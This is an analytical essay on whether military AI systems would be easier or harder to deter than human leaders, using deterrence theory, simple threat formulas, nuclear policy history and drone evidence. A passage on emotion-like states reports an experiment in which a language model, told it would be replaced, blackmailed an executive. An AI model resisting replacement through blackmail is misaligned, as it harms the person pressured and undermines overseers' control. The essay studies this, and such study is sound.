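# Would AI Decision-Makers Be Easier or Harder to Deter than Human Leaders?

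## What deterrence requires of the party being threatened

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by threatening to punish them or make the action fail if they do. States use it against other states and courts use it against would-be burglars, and until recently people could assume that a human would receive the threat. Artificial intelligence (AI) weakens that assumption. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists present and near-term military uses of AI that include systems that recommend courses of action to commanders and systems that make some decisions themselves. If software makes or shapes a decision about using force, a rival's threat has to influence the software or a person it advises. Would the threat work more or less reliably than it does on a human leader?

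One quick answer is that threats cannot deter a machine, because machines feel no fear. The American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) gave the study of deterrence much of its vocabulary, gives an example that fits this view. In the book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he describes drivers who get their way at an intersection by threatening a collision, in the hope that the other driver values his car and his limbs. He adds that such a threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

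The opposite answer is that a machine is the ideal target for a threat because it calculates coolly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that tired and angry people make deadly errors in war. Tiredness and anger can also make a threat less effective. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book, Schelling imagines Soviet leaders who reliably know where their interests lie and would never destroy their country out of obstinacy. He argues that the United States could threaten such leaders with almost anything, so long as they believed it. A program that can't get angry seems to fit his description well.

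The first answer depends on the unstated assumption that a decision-maker must feel a cost to weigh it, and the second on the unstated assumption that one who calculates well will weigh the costs the threatener has in mind.

### The vocabulary of threats

Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. An army strong enough to seize a town can do so whatever the defenders want, and this kind of force also works on weeds and floods. Hurting someone gains nothing directly and works only if somebody changes a decision to avoid it, so it needs a victim "that can feel pain or has something to lose". The second condition can be met without the first. A chess program feels no pain, but it has a queen to lose and will move to keep her. Shooting down a drone or jamming its radio is brute force, which may be excellent defence but does not deter the drone.

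Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, or compellence, Schelling's word for using a threat to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. Schelling says the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A government that deters can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, but one that compels has to start an action, set a deadline, and specify how far the other side must withdraw. In 1962, American warnings failed to keep the Soviet Union from installing missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy then faced the harder problem of getting them removed. He solved it partly with a naval blockade, which left the next dangerous step to the Soviet ships.

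The distinction will matter for machines because an automated campaign may already be running when the threat arrives, and demanding that it halt is much like compellence. Scholars generally expect compellence to fail more often. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, gives three reasons: the target visibly gives in, which embarrasses leaders; psychological biases make people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new; and yielding can leave the target materially weaker against the next demand. Embarrassment and bias may have no counterpart in software, but the loss of material strength would be the same whether a human or a machine decides.

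Threats can also be divided into punishment and denial. Punishment means hurting the other side if it acts, for example by destroying an invader's cities even if he keeps the province he seized. Denial means making the action fail, for example by defeating him in the battle for the province. A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz count a threat as potentially effective even if the target is not certain of this, as long as it sees an unacceptably high risk.

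A threat also needs a promise, which Schelling calls the assurance, that it won't be carried out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes that stopping will keep him alive, because if he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop.

Here, a party is "deterrable" if a threat is likely to make it refrain from an action it would otherwise take. Deterrence is often confused with restraint. A system that its developers have trained never to recommend an attack is restrained, which may be a very good thing, but it is not deterred, because it would behave the same way without a threat.

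### The arithmetic of a threat

Strategists began to model threats as games in the 1950s. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a March 1959 lecture, gives the victim two choices, to resist or to comply, and the threatener two, to accept or to punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off too, which makes every threat somewhat implausible. According to Schaub (2009), the threatener must make the expected value of defiance (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood) lower than that of compliance. Denial does this by reducing the benefits of defiance, and punishment by increasing the harm that follows it.

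In symbols, let B be what the target gains by acting if nobody interferes, S the value of leaving things as they are, and C the threatened cost. Let p be the target's own estimate of the chance that the threatener follows through, and suppose that in this case the target loses its gain as well as suffering the cost. Comparing people with machines takes one more quantity, the cost weight w. It measures how much a threatened cost counts in the decision-maker's choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Acting is then worth (1 − p)B − pwC on average. Refraining is worth S. The target refrains when

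p > (B − S) / (B + wC)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The target holds back if it believes the threat is at least this likely to be carried out, so a party with a low threshold is easy to deter. If B is no bigger than S, the threshold is zero or less, and the target has no reason to act even without the threat.

This example uses the illustrative values B = 10, S = 2 and C = 90. The first column of results below uses the formula unchanged. The other two separate the threat into punishment alone, where the target suffers the cost but keeps its gain, and denial alone, where it loses the gain but suffers no further cost.

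| Cost weight | Punishment with loss of the gain | Punishment alone | Denial alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| w = 0 | 0.80 | no threshold: it always acts | 0.80 |

A decision-maker that gives full weight to the harm it would suffer will hold back at an 8% chance of the threat being carried out. One that counts only a tenth of the harm holds back only at 42%. One that ignores the harm holds back only at 80%, and then because of the prospect of failing. The claim that threats mean nothing to a fearless machine is therefore true only of threats of pure punishment. Near-certain failure will still stop any agent that cares about achieving its goal, provided the status quo is worth something to it.

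A very small cost weight is very different in practice from a weight of exactly zero. With w = 0.1, a threatener who multiplies the cost by ten gets the threshold back down to 0.08, because only the product of w and C enters the formula. If w = 0, no amount of added destruction has any effect. Raising C often lowers p, however. Schelling remarks that tanks sent to control a riot may fail to impress the crowd because they threaten too much.

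The same arithmetic can include doubt about the assurance. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that it will suffer the full blow, and lose the status quo too, even if it does nothing. The threshold then rises from 0.08 to 0.54 for the party that minds the cost fully, but only from 0.80 to 0.90 for the cost-blind party. Caring about costs makes a party easy to deter when it trusts the assurance, but also much more sensitive to the suspicion that an attack is coming anyway. Schelling saw this danger in surprise attack, where an enemy who believes a blow is coming has a stronger incentive to strike, and to strike quickly.

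Human leaders can't simply be assigned w = 1 and machines w = 0, because leaders often order actions that harm other people rather than themselves. Schelling notes that the German bombs of 1940 were pure pain to Londoners but a source of inefficiency to Churchill, whom a few casualties were never going to coerce. On Schelling's reading, Hitler could not be coerced at all. Some of his generals could, but they lacked the organisation and skill to act. A government's w depends on whose losses matter to which leaders, and on who holds authority at the time. Japan's surrender in 1945 resulted as much from shifts of power within the government as from anyone changing their mind.

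The formula also assumes a good deal about the party expected to apply it. Writing about Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian leader whom Western diplomats tried and failed to pressure in the early 1950s, Schelling observes that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. A more detailed list of requirements helps in comparing people with machines. The target has to care about the cost, or at least about failing, and it has to believe the threat. It needs enough time to weigh the threat before acting, and it must do so consistently enough for the threatener to tell which threats will work. It must also still be able to back down, which even sensible operators cannot do after launching a missile that nobody can recall.

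### Being deterred and deterring others

Much of the writing on AI and deterrence is about whether a state can frighten its rivals more effectively by handing decisions to machines, which is a different question from whether those machines can be deterred. Lonergan treats AI as an object of deterrence separately from AI as a means of it. This distinction is useful because the same trait can have opposite effects in the two roles.

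Indifference to consequences can make a threat more believable. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who carries explosives in his jacket and avoids arrest because the London police believe he would set them off. That belief protects him whether or not he would actually do it, while a more calculating man with the same jacket would be in prison. Schwartz and Horowitz apply the idea to computers. They argue that a computer does not consider whether a nuclear launch would be irrational or ruinous unless programmers build that in, so a leader who gives it control over the launch makes the threat more believable. This is a form of pre-commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down so that others believe the threat.

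The same indifference that raised p in the opponent's mind when the computer made a threat gives the computer a cost weight of zero when it receives one, and its threshold rises from 0.08 to 0.80. Deterrability is a property of the threatened party, so a finding that people take automated threats more seriously is no evidence about how an automated system would respond to a threat from people.

### Three kinds of machine and three roles

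"AI" covers systems that would handle a threat in quite different ways.

The simplest automated systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, taking a certain step if certain conditions hold. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter, the Soviet Union's semi-automated system for nuclear retaliation, was of this type. Such a system weighs costs only if somebody programmed it to, and a threat changes its behaviour only if the engineers wrote a rule for threats. The people who designed the system and decided to switch it on did any weighing beforehand, so a rival would have to deter them.

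Trained optimisers are programs, such as DeepMind's Go players, that adjust themselves over many examples or practice games to score as highly as possible on some objective. Their cost weight depends on how they are scored. If lost ships subtract points in training, the finished system should try to avoid losing ships. If nothing in training subtracted points for a burning city, there is little reason to expect the system to avoid that loss. An optimiser might therefore have a cost weight near 1 for some losses and 0 for others, and a threatener would need to know which. The optimiser would also need to have learned what an ultimatum is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, in discussing early-warning systems, that there is no large record of nuclear attacks to train on. The substitute is simulated data, and a system trained on it will learn about threats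 only what the simulation's designers included.

Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer, reason and choose actions in words. They can read a threat worded as a foreign ministry would word it, and produce an argument about whether to believe it. But nobody has specified how heavily they weigh losses, and that weight may not be a single stable number. Lonergan describes the output of such systems as something of a black box even to the engineers who built them. This is a problem for anyone threatening them, who according to Schelling has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him".

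An AI's role matters as much as its type. In decision support, AI informs or recommends while a human decides. The rival is still threatening a person, but the AI may supply that person's estimate of p or C, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) can make the person less likely to correct it. A delegated agent can choose actions itself within limits set by officials. A rival can try to influence the agent's choices directly or press the officials to tighten its limits. If an AI has full authority, no officials can restrain it this way, so deterrence depends on how the AI itself treats the threat.

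Schelling remarked that what is pain at one level of decision can be a mere obstacle at another. A threat to destroy two hundred drones may register in the software that steers them as a reduction in available aircraft, while the finance ministry that paid for them sees a loss worth avoiding. The threat may work if the ministry can call the drones back, but otherwise the ministry's reluctance to lose them has no effect.

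Three kinds of machine in three roles make nine combinations, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Lonergan, coming from the military side, also holds that there is no single "military AI" to generalise about.

### What governments have promised about nuclear use

Several governments have ruled out, at least on paper, giving AI full authority over nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The word "informing" means the pledge also partly covers AI's role as an adviser. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Section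 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Britain and France have made some level of public commitment too, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but Russia has not.

The guest commentary in AI Frontiers, published in June 2026, argues that these promises are hardly needed because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the most important decision of their lives. It also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in selecting nuclear targets, which are mostly large and chosen in advance. Its best evidence is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A secret programme would probably not appear in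 published requests, but they still indicate that the money is going into conventional war, where AI already helps commanders find and sort targets.

The argument from leaders' self-regard is weaker for a government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that such governments will be more tempted by automation, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Moscow has already partly automated nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a leader who wants to extract concessions, rather than ensure survival, may automate because it alarms people.

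All of these commitments concern nuclear weapons. They do not limit the authority a government may give software over a drone swarm, an air-defence battery or a cyber operation. Apart from the American wording of 2022, they also barely address leaders who make the decision themselves but ask a machine what to do.

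## Fear and anger: does a threat have to be felt?

People usually react emotionally to a threat before working out whether to believe it. Fear tends to make the threat more effective and anger less so. Whether a machine without these emotions would be harder to deter therefore depends on which effect they would have had in a person.

### What emotion does to a threatened person

Suppose a rival warns a president that it will bomb her country's ports if her navy crosses a certain line at sea. If the warning frightens her, she will probably think the bombing more likely and weigh the damage to the ports more heavily against whatever she hoped to gain. Both changes push her towards keeping the ships back.

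If the warning makes her angry, she is quicker to conclude that the rival is bluffing or that her air defences will cope, and losing the ports starts to seem acceptable. Anger also gives her a new reason to act, because she now wants to hurt the rival for its own sake. Humiliation makes keeping the ships back worse, because she would be obeying in public. In the earlier numerical example, a leader who valued the status quo at 2 held back once the chance of punishment reached 8%. If obeying feels so shameful that she values it at −20, she holds back only once the chance reaches 30%, even though the rival has the same number of bombers.

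The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner tested this opposition in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001). They expected fear and anger to affect judgments of risk differently, though both are unpleasant, because anger comes with a sense of certainty and control that fear lacks. They measured how fearful and how angry participants generally were, then asked them to choose between safe and risky responses to an imaginary epidemic and to estimate their chances of experiencing good and bad events. In another version, they induced the emotions. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and chose cautiously, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Since nobody was threatening the participants, the experiments support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence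 of its size in a crisis.

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* that revenge evolved because it deterred attackers in the small groups in which humans once lived. They rely on evolutionary reasoning, comparisons with other primates and existing research on the pleasure of striking back, not on a new experiment with leaders. In their account, an avenger retaliates because he expects to enjoy it, not to prevent the next attack, and this expectation overrides the weighing of costs and benefits. They think this explains why few people doubt that a country left in ruins by a nuclear attack would fire back, even though it would gain nothing by doing so.

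The anger that makes a person's threat believable also makes that person hard to deter, and the same is true of an automated launch system's indifference. Someone angry enough to retaliate despite the consequences is unlikely to heed a warning against counter-escalation (answering an attack or threat with a more severe step). McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi also use anger to explain the role of small detachments of advisers on allied soil. Such a force can't win a battle, but the deaths of its members would provoke the anger that drives a larger war. The destruction of a detachment of robots would presumably provoke much less anger.

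Brinkmanship means coercing an opponent by raising the shared risk of a disaster that neither side wants. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out that somebody in a nuclear crisis usually still has to choose to escalate, and that if everyone chose rationally, the chance of an all-out exchange should be zero. Accidents and false alarms account for part of the risk. They argue that human psychology accounts for more of it, because people under extreme stress do not make calm, calculated choices.

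Fear can also strengthen the temptation to strike first that worried Schelling. In a 2021 interview for the Carnegie Council, the political psychologist Kenneth Payne cited the Greek historian Thucydides, who held that Sparta went to war because it feared Athens' rising power. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) describes a modern version of the problem, in which decision-makers under pressure tend to exaggerate the chance that an adversary is about to attack and then to overestimate the advantage of striking first. A machine that felt nothing would also be free of this panic.

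### Payne: strategy without evolved emotions

Payne (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, that AI could change strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons left decisions about war to human minds, whereas an AI is not an embodied social animal and has no evolved emotions or motives. Payne does not rule out that engineers might program in some imitation of human emotions, or that a future general AI might develop its own motives.

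People tend to value what they have above what they might gain, and to gamble more when they are losing. Payne thinks this tendency, called loss aversion, helps defenders, who fight hard to keep what they hold. A machine's resolve and appetite for risk don't depend on loss aversion, and for this reason, along with the advantages of speed and initiative, he expects AI to favour the attacker. The lack of loss aversion could make a machine either harder or easier to deter. A machine that doesn't overvalue its possessions should be less deterred by a threat to take them, but it also shouldn't gamble recklessly to recover them, as a cornered government might.

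Payne also discusses wounded prestige, which can make people fight harder and even create the aims they fight for. An AI without a concern for prestige might not respond to a provocation in the same way. Payne is ambivalent about whether this is an advantage, because people often find out what they want, and how badly they want it, only after fighting has started. An AI that overlooks an insult may therefore fail to do what its own side now wants.

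Payne thinks the main danger is that a machine may solve a problem differently from how the humans who set it would have, given the same speed and brainpower. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz observed that real wars stay limited partly because the people fighting them want particular things. Payne warns that wars involving AI need not have the same limits. If officials tell a system in advance to escalate whenever its side's reputation or credibility requires it, the system may not be able to consider the consequences in time to change course.

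Payne's main historical evidence comes from the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He describes American officials in 1962 feeling their way forward in confusion and fear, and concludes that human psychology is not necessarily a weakness in strategy. Game theorists never managed to take the emotion out of strategy, but Payne thinks AI will, and that this may be its greatest risk. Cuba is only one crisis, though, and it ended well. Payne also writes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, partly caused the crisis by failing to anticipate how others would react, and that the NATO exercise Able Archer accidentally caused alarm in 1983. Humans had emotions in all of these cases, including the ones in which they blundered.

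None of this is a claim that machines cannot be deterred. According to the publisher's description, Payne's *I, Warbot* (2021) explores how one might deter an intelligent machine. Salisbury's review, *Warbots* (2021), reports that the book imagines a team of human and machine decision-makers called the "Universal Schelling Machine". One question this thought experiment leaves open is whether an enemy would treat the team as if it were human or would calculate its risks differently because of the AI. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne said that machines struggle with questions such as what an opponent intends and how hard he will fight to keep what he has. Anyone who receives a threat has to answer those questions before deciding whether to believe it.

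### Johnson: machines that cannot read a signal

James Johnson, another scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, is more concerned with empathy than with fear. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (Journal of Strategic Studies, published online in 2020), he argues that algorithms pursuing fixed goals can't empathise with humans and so can't reliably tell what an adversary intends. States often communicate through military action. For example, a government may move bombers forward to show it will fight if it must, while hoping it won't have to. Johnson expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

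Payne's argument about prestige and loss aversion concerns a machine's goals and how heavily it weighs losses, while Johnson's concerns its beliefs. A machine could give full weight to a threatened loss and still ignore the threat because it didn't recognise the bombers as a warning. It could also mistake the bombers for the start of an attack and conclude that holding back would not keep it safe. Making the threat more severe would not fix either failure, and would probably make the second worse.

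Johnson also worries that commanders who trust a system's predictions too much may lose the uncertainty that makes them careful and try things they would once have thought too risky. These commanders can still be frightened, but the system's seemingly confident predictions have reassured them. Johnson concedes that AI may react faster than human commanders and have fewer of their shortcomings, among which he counts emotion.

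If machines decided on both sides, a threatener would lose much of what scholars have learned about how people respond to threats. The basic reasoning of deterrence would survive, because comparing the value of acting with the value of refraining does not require a human. Johnson therefore goes too far when he speculates, in his companion article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that a theory built on human perception and intuition would be "effectively redundant" in that case. Payne remarks that leaders in real nuclear crises bore little resemblance to the abstract calculators of game theory. A machine with well-specified goals might resemble those calculators more closely.

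Johnson's claim about signals has little empirical support. He cites a war game run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which escalation risk was generally lower when humans made most of the decisions. The explanation given was that people left more time to de-escalate and understood signals better than an algorithm would. But Payne recalled in his interview that, as far as he knew, no computers took part. Human players imagined that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. They assumed that the enemy would leave more to its machine, and felt pressure to escalate before it did. The game is therefore better evidence of how people behave when they fear an opponent's machine than of how a machine interprets signals.

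People also misread each other, as Khrushchev did, and it isn't obvious that predicting someone's feelings requires sharing them. Johnson himself describes RAID, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to predict the goals, movements and possibly emotions of enemy forces up to five hours ahead. In tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. Those tests covered tactical ground operations, which are very different from interpreting a foreign ministry's hints, but they suggest that testing, rather than a definition, should settle whether machines can read opponents.

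### Does no fear mean no deterrence?

A machine that feels no fear can still be deterred if its objective counts the threatened loss, because a scoring rule can give that loss weight just as a feeling can. For example, designers might score an air-raid planning program by the value of the targets its plan would destroy minus the value of the aircraft it would lose. If the enemy credibly threatens to shoot down anything approaching a certain dam, the program will drop the dam from its plan when the expected losses exceed the dam's value.

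Now suppose the enemy instead threatens to destroy the power grid of the attacker's capital if the dam is hit. The program's score includes targets and aircraft but not power grids, so the plan stays the same. A human officer with the same written instructions would probably stop and call someone. His orders don't mention the grid either, but he can imagine the blackout and is afraid of causing it. Fear makes people somewhat cautious about things that nobody thought to write down.

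The argument from fearlessness therefore still holds when a machine's objective leaves out the cost being threatened. This fits Payne's worry that humans may state a task differently from how they would carry it out. He also says that soldiers applying rules of engagement often fudge hard choices in the moment, while a machine's programmers have to specify its choices beforehand and cannot foresee every contingency. Designers could add power grids, hospitals and the risk of nuclear war to the objective, but an enemy can choose what to threaten after they have finished the list.

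They could also try to reproduce the effects of fear without the feeling, for example by making the program stop and ask a human whenever a threat falls outside its instructions. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi make a similar point about the side making the threat. They write that a believable policy of retaliation doesn't require hateful policymakers, as long as the policy is automatic, irreversible and disproportionate, as human vengeance is. If rules can replace rage, other rules can presumably do some of what fear does. But a rule to stop and ask is useful only when somebody has time to answer, and people may switch it off if it interrupts them too often.

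An unfeeling machine also lacks anger. The threat to bomb the port can't humiliate it, so being threatened doesn't in itself make complying less attractive. It won't enjoy revenge, and it has no pride to protect unless its designers have given it a goal that works like pride. Payne's example of a system that escalates to protect its side's credibility shows how this could happen. Such a system could respond to an ultimatum much as an insulted king would, and it would not calm down afterwards.

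Users can also unintentionally put their own fear into a machine that feels nothing, and its output can then make them more afraid. In 1979, according to Salisbury, the Soviet intelligence service was building a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American nuclear attack using more than 40,000 indicators. Johnson notes that the data were often biased, and that the program's output then increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to win by striking first.

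### Emotion-like states in language models

The unfeeling machine discussed so far is one whose designers specify what it values. But much of the text that language models learn from is by or about people who are frightened, furious or ashamed. The models may have picked up something like the imitation of human emotion that Payne mentioned as a possibility, without anybody programming it.

Prompts that describe an emotion can change how language models play strategic games. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, Mozikov and colleagues (2024) assigned emotions to OpenAI's models in their instructions and had them play bargaining and cooperation games. GPT-3.5's play changed in ways that resembled human behaviour, particularly in bargaining. GPT-4's choices mostly stayed consistent whatever the emotion, although anger could disrupt them. Both models are long out of date, and a model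 whose instructions describe it as angry may only be acting the part. Acted anger would still be a problem for someone making a threat if it changed the model's choice.

In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read accounts of traumatic events and then complete a standard anxiety questionnaire for humans. Its anxiety score more than doubled. Relaxation exercises lowered the score, but not to its original level. This is weaker evidence here because the experiment measured questionnaire answers rather than decisions about risk.

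*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, examined the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model did other tasks. In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail him, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also led to more blackmail. When the researchers greatly strengthened the pattern for anger, the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, which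 removed its leverage for blackmail.

These results look much like the human ones. Something like nervousness restrained the model, and something like anger made it act against its own advantage. Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, they could show that the patterns influenced the model's choices and didn't merely accompany them. The study does not establish that the model feels anything, but a state that reliably makes a system more careful will have some of the same effects as fear even if the system doesn't feel it.

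A threatener would need to know which of these states a threat produces. Something like nervousness may restrain the model, but something like desperation may provoke a threat in return. The Anthropic experiment doesn't show which a threat would produce, because the researchers varied the strength of the internal patterns and not the credibility or severity of a threat. But it does give a reason to doubt that a language model will be as unprovokable as the air-raid planner.

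## Self-preservation: what a leader can lose and a machine cannot

A ruler who cares little about his subjects usually still cares about himself. If threats to his cities don't deter him, an enemy can threaten his life or his hold on power. Software has no life to lose in the way a ruler does, and if an enemy destroys the computer it runs on, its owners can start another copy. Handing decisions to machines could therefore remove a kind of threat that should work even on callous rulers. How much this matters depends on how well threats against leaders work, and on whether a machine might have its own reasons to stay switched on.

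### Threatening the people in charge

The United States planned threats of this kind during the Cold War. On 25 July 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, or PD-59, a secret order on nuclear targeting. In the declassified text, the U.S. State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, Carter calls for planned strikes on Soviet military forces, the industry that directly supports them and "political control targets". He wants to be able to attack the political control system at once or to delay that attack for a long time. The directive doesn't mention killing particular leaders.

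Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the reasoning to allied defence ministers that August. According to NZPA's *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries*, a news agency report from a few days later, he wrote that even a limited American response could do unacceptable damage to what Soviet leaders valued most. He listed political and military control first, then military power and war industry, and did not include Soviet citizens.

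The formula from the first section shows why such a threat might work. With the same illustrative values, a ruler who counts only a tenth of his country's losses holds back once he puts the chance of punishment above 42%. If the attack would also bring him a personal loss of 50, which he counts in full, that threshold falls to 12%.

In October 1981, Ronald Reagan's administration replaced PD-59 with *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. It ranks national political and military leaders second in priority for allocating weapons, after nuclear forces and the systems that control them. But it also requires plans that would let the president delay attacks on those leaders for a long time. Delaying the attacks would leave the Soviet Union with a government that could stop the war and still had something to lose.

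The delay partly answers an objection that Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, raised when news of PD-59 leaked. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Stone asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed Soviet command centres. Killing the leaders carries out the threat but also removes the people it was meant to influence.

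It is hard to tell whether this kind of targeting deterred anyone. Even the officials who shaped the policy disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared. At a meeting in April 1979, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population deterred Soviet leaders most, but Brown disagreed. The National Security Archive cites post-Cold War studies that found Soviet leaders already believed neither side could win a nuclear war. If so, the danger to their country may have been enough to deter them, and the personal danger may have added little.

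It may even have done harm. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the reported emphasis on targeting leaders and command systems could only make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable. A leader who suspects that the enemy will try to kill him whatever he does has less reason to hold back.

Threatening a command bunker is partly a threat of denial, because losing the bunker would disrupt the war effort whether or not anybody inside feared dying. That part of the threat would work just as well if the bunker contained only computers.

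### What a leader loses by giving in

Leaders also have enemies at home, who can make a foreign threat less effective. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans asked why governments kept fighting the First World War for four years. He argued that leaders care about what happens to them after they lose office as well as about whether they lose it. A democratic prime minister who loses a war can usually leave office without further punishment. The rulers of imperial Germany had repressed enough people to make enemies but not enough to be safe from them, and could expect severe punishment even after a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat could hardly be worse for them personally, so they had reason to gamble on a victory large enough to save them.

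In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza looked for the same pattern across more than eighty years of international conflict. They argue that leaders who expect to leave office in the regular way, for example by losing an election, have much to lose from starting a conflict and little to gain, and that the reverse is true for leaders who expect a coup or a revolution. Since they could not directly observe what past leaders expected, their statistical analysis relies on inferring the danger each leader faced from his circumstances.

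In their 2010 article *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans turn the idea into a formal model of bargaining. In the model, a leader concedes more for peace when the outcome has less effect on his hold on office and when losing office would be less painful. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime become involved in wars. It also offers an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other, since democratic leaders tend to fare relatively well after leaving office.

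A personal stake can therefore make a leader either easier or harder to deter. An enemy's missiles endanger him if he defies the threat, while a coup endangers him if he gives in. To put both into the formula, let K be the personal cost he suffers if the enemy carries out the threat, and Y the personal cost of giving in. He refrains when

p > (B − S + Y) / (B + wC + K)

The table keeps B = 10, S = 2 and C = 90, and assumes that every decision-maker gives the country's losses a weight of 0.1.

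| Decision-maker | K | Y | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in danger only from the enemy | 50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Machine with no personal stake | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Leader in danger from the enemy and, if he gives in, from his own side | 50 | 50 | 0.84 |
| Leader in danger only from his own side | 0 | 50 | above 1: no threat works |

Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. The machine is harder to deter than a leader who can retire safely after backing down, and easier to deter than one whose generals would shoot him for it. People who say machines are harder to deter because they have nothing to lose are probably imagining the first kind of leader, but the leaders who have most alarmed their neighbours have often resembled the second.

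### Why a copy has less to lose

A delegated agent has no personal stake because its software can be copied and restarted elsewhere. Suppose an agent runs an air campaign from a data centre, and the enemy threatens to bomb the data centre unless the raids stop. If the agent's owners keep a copy at another base and can have it running within an hour, the bombing would delay the campaign by about an hour. The same bombing would kill a general directing the raids from that building, even though his deputy might take over just as quickly.

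Governments have long tried to make their leaders replaceable in a similar way. PD-59 refers to another of Carter's directives, which sought greater continuity of government if deterrence failed. Succession plans preserve the office, which reduces what an enemy can gain by attacking it, but the person who holds the office still has a strong reason to avoid being bombed. An agent that cares only about the campaign lacks that reason, because its copy will pursue the campaign just as well.

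Copies do need computers, electricity, and both a connection to the forces they direct and permission to use it. An enemy that can destroy every suitable data centre, or cut the links to the aircraft, can stop the campaign however many backups exist. Carter's directive holds that stability depends as much on command and communications systems that can survive an attack as on the size of nuclear arsenals, and this would be at least as true of a command system made of software. But a threat to eliminate every copy is hard to believe, because the enemy would have to know where all of them are, and a backup drive is much easier to hide than a president.

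### What drones show about expendable machines

Armed forces already use expendable machines. Drones are the closest real evidence on how this affects deterrence, and they suggest two opposing effects.

Drones make risky missions easier to start. Sacks (2023) argues in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that replacing people with uncrewed systems may lower the political barriers to escalatory operations, especially for armed forces that place a high value on human life. In the earlier example, a government that stood to lose 90 held back once the chance of punishment reached 8%. If sending a drone reduces the possible loss to 10, the government holds back only once that chance reaches 40%. A threat to shoot down anything that crosses a border should therefore deter fewer drone flights than crewed ones.

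Losing a drone, though, may provoke less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had national security professionals play through crisis scenarios in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone escalated less. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and considers both practical and emotional reasons for it, since losing a drone costs less and leaves no dead crew to avenge. He also checked the result with a survey experiment and archival research, which helps because expert players are scarce and a wargame therefore yields few independent decisions.

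A real crisis went much the same way in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump prepared to retaliate, then called off the strike. He said afterwards that he had been told it might kill 150 people, and that this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Other considerations may have influenced him, and one crisis can't show what he would have done if a pilot had died.

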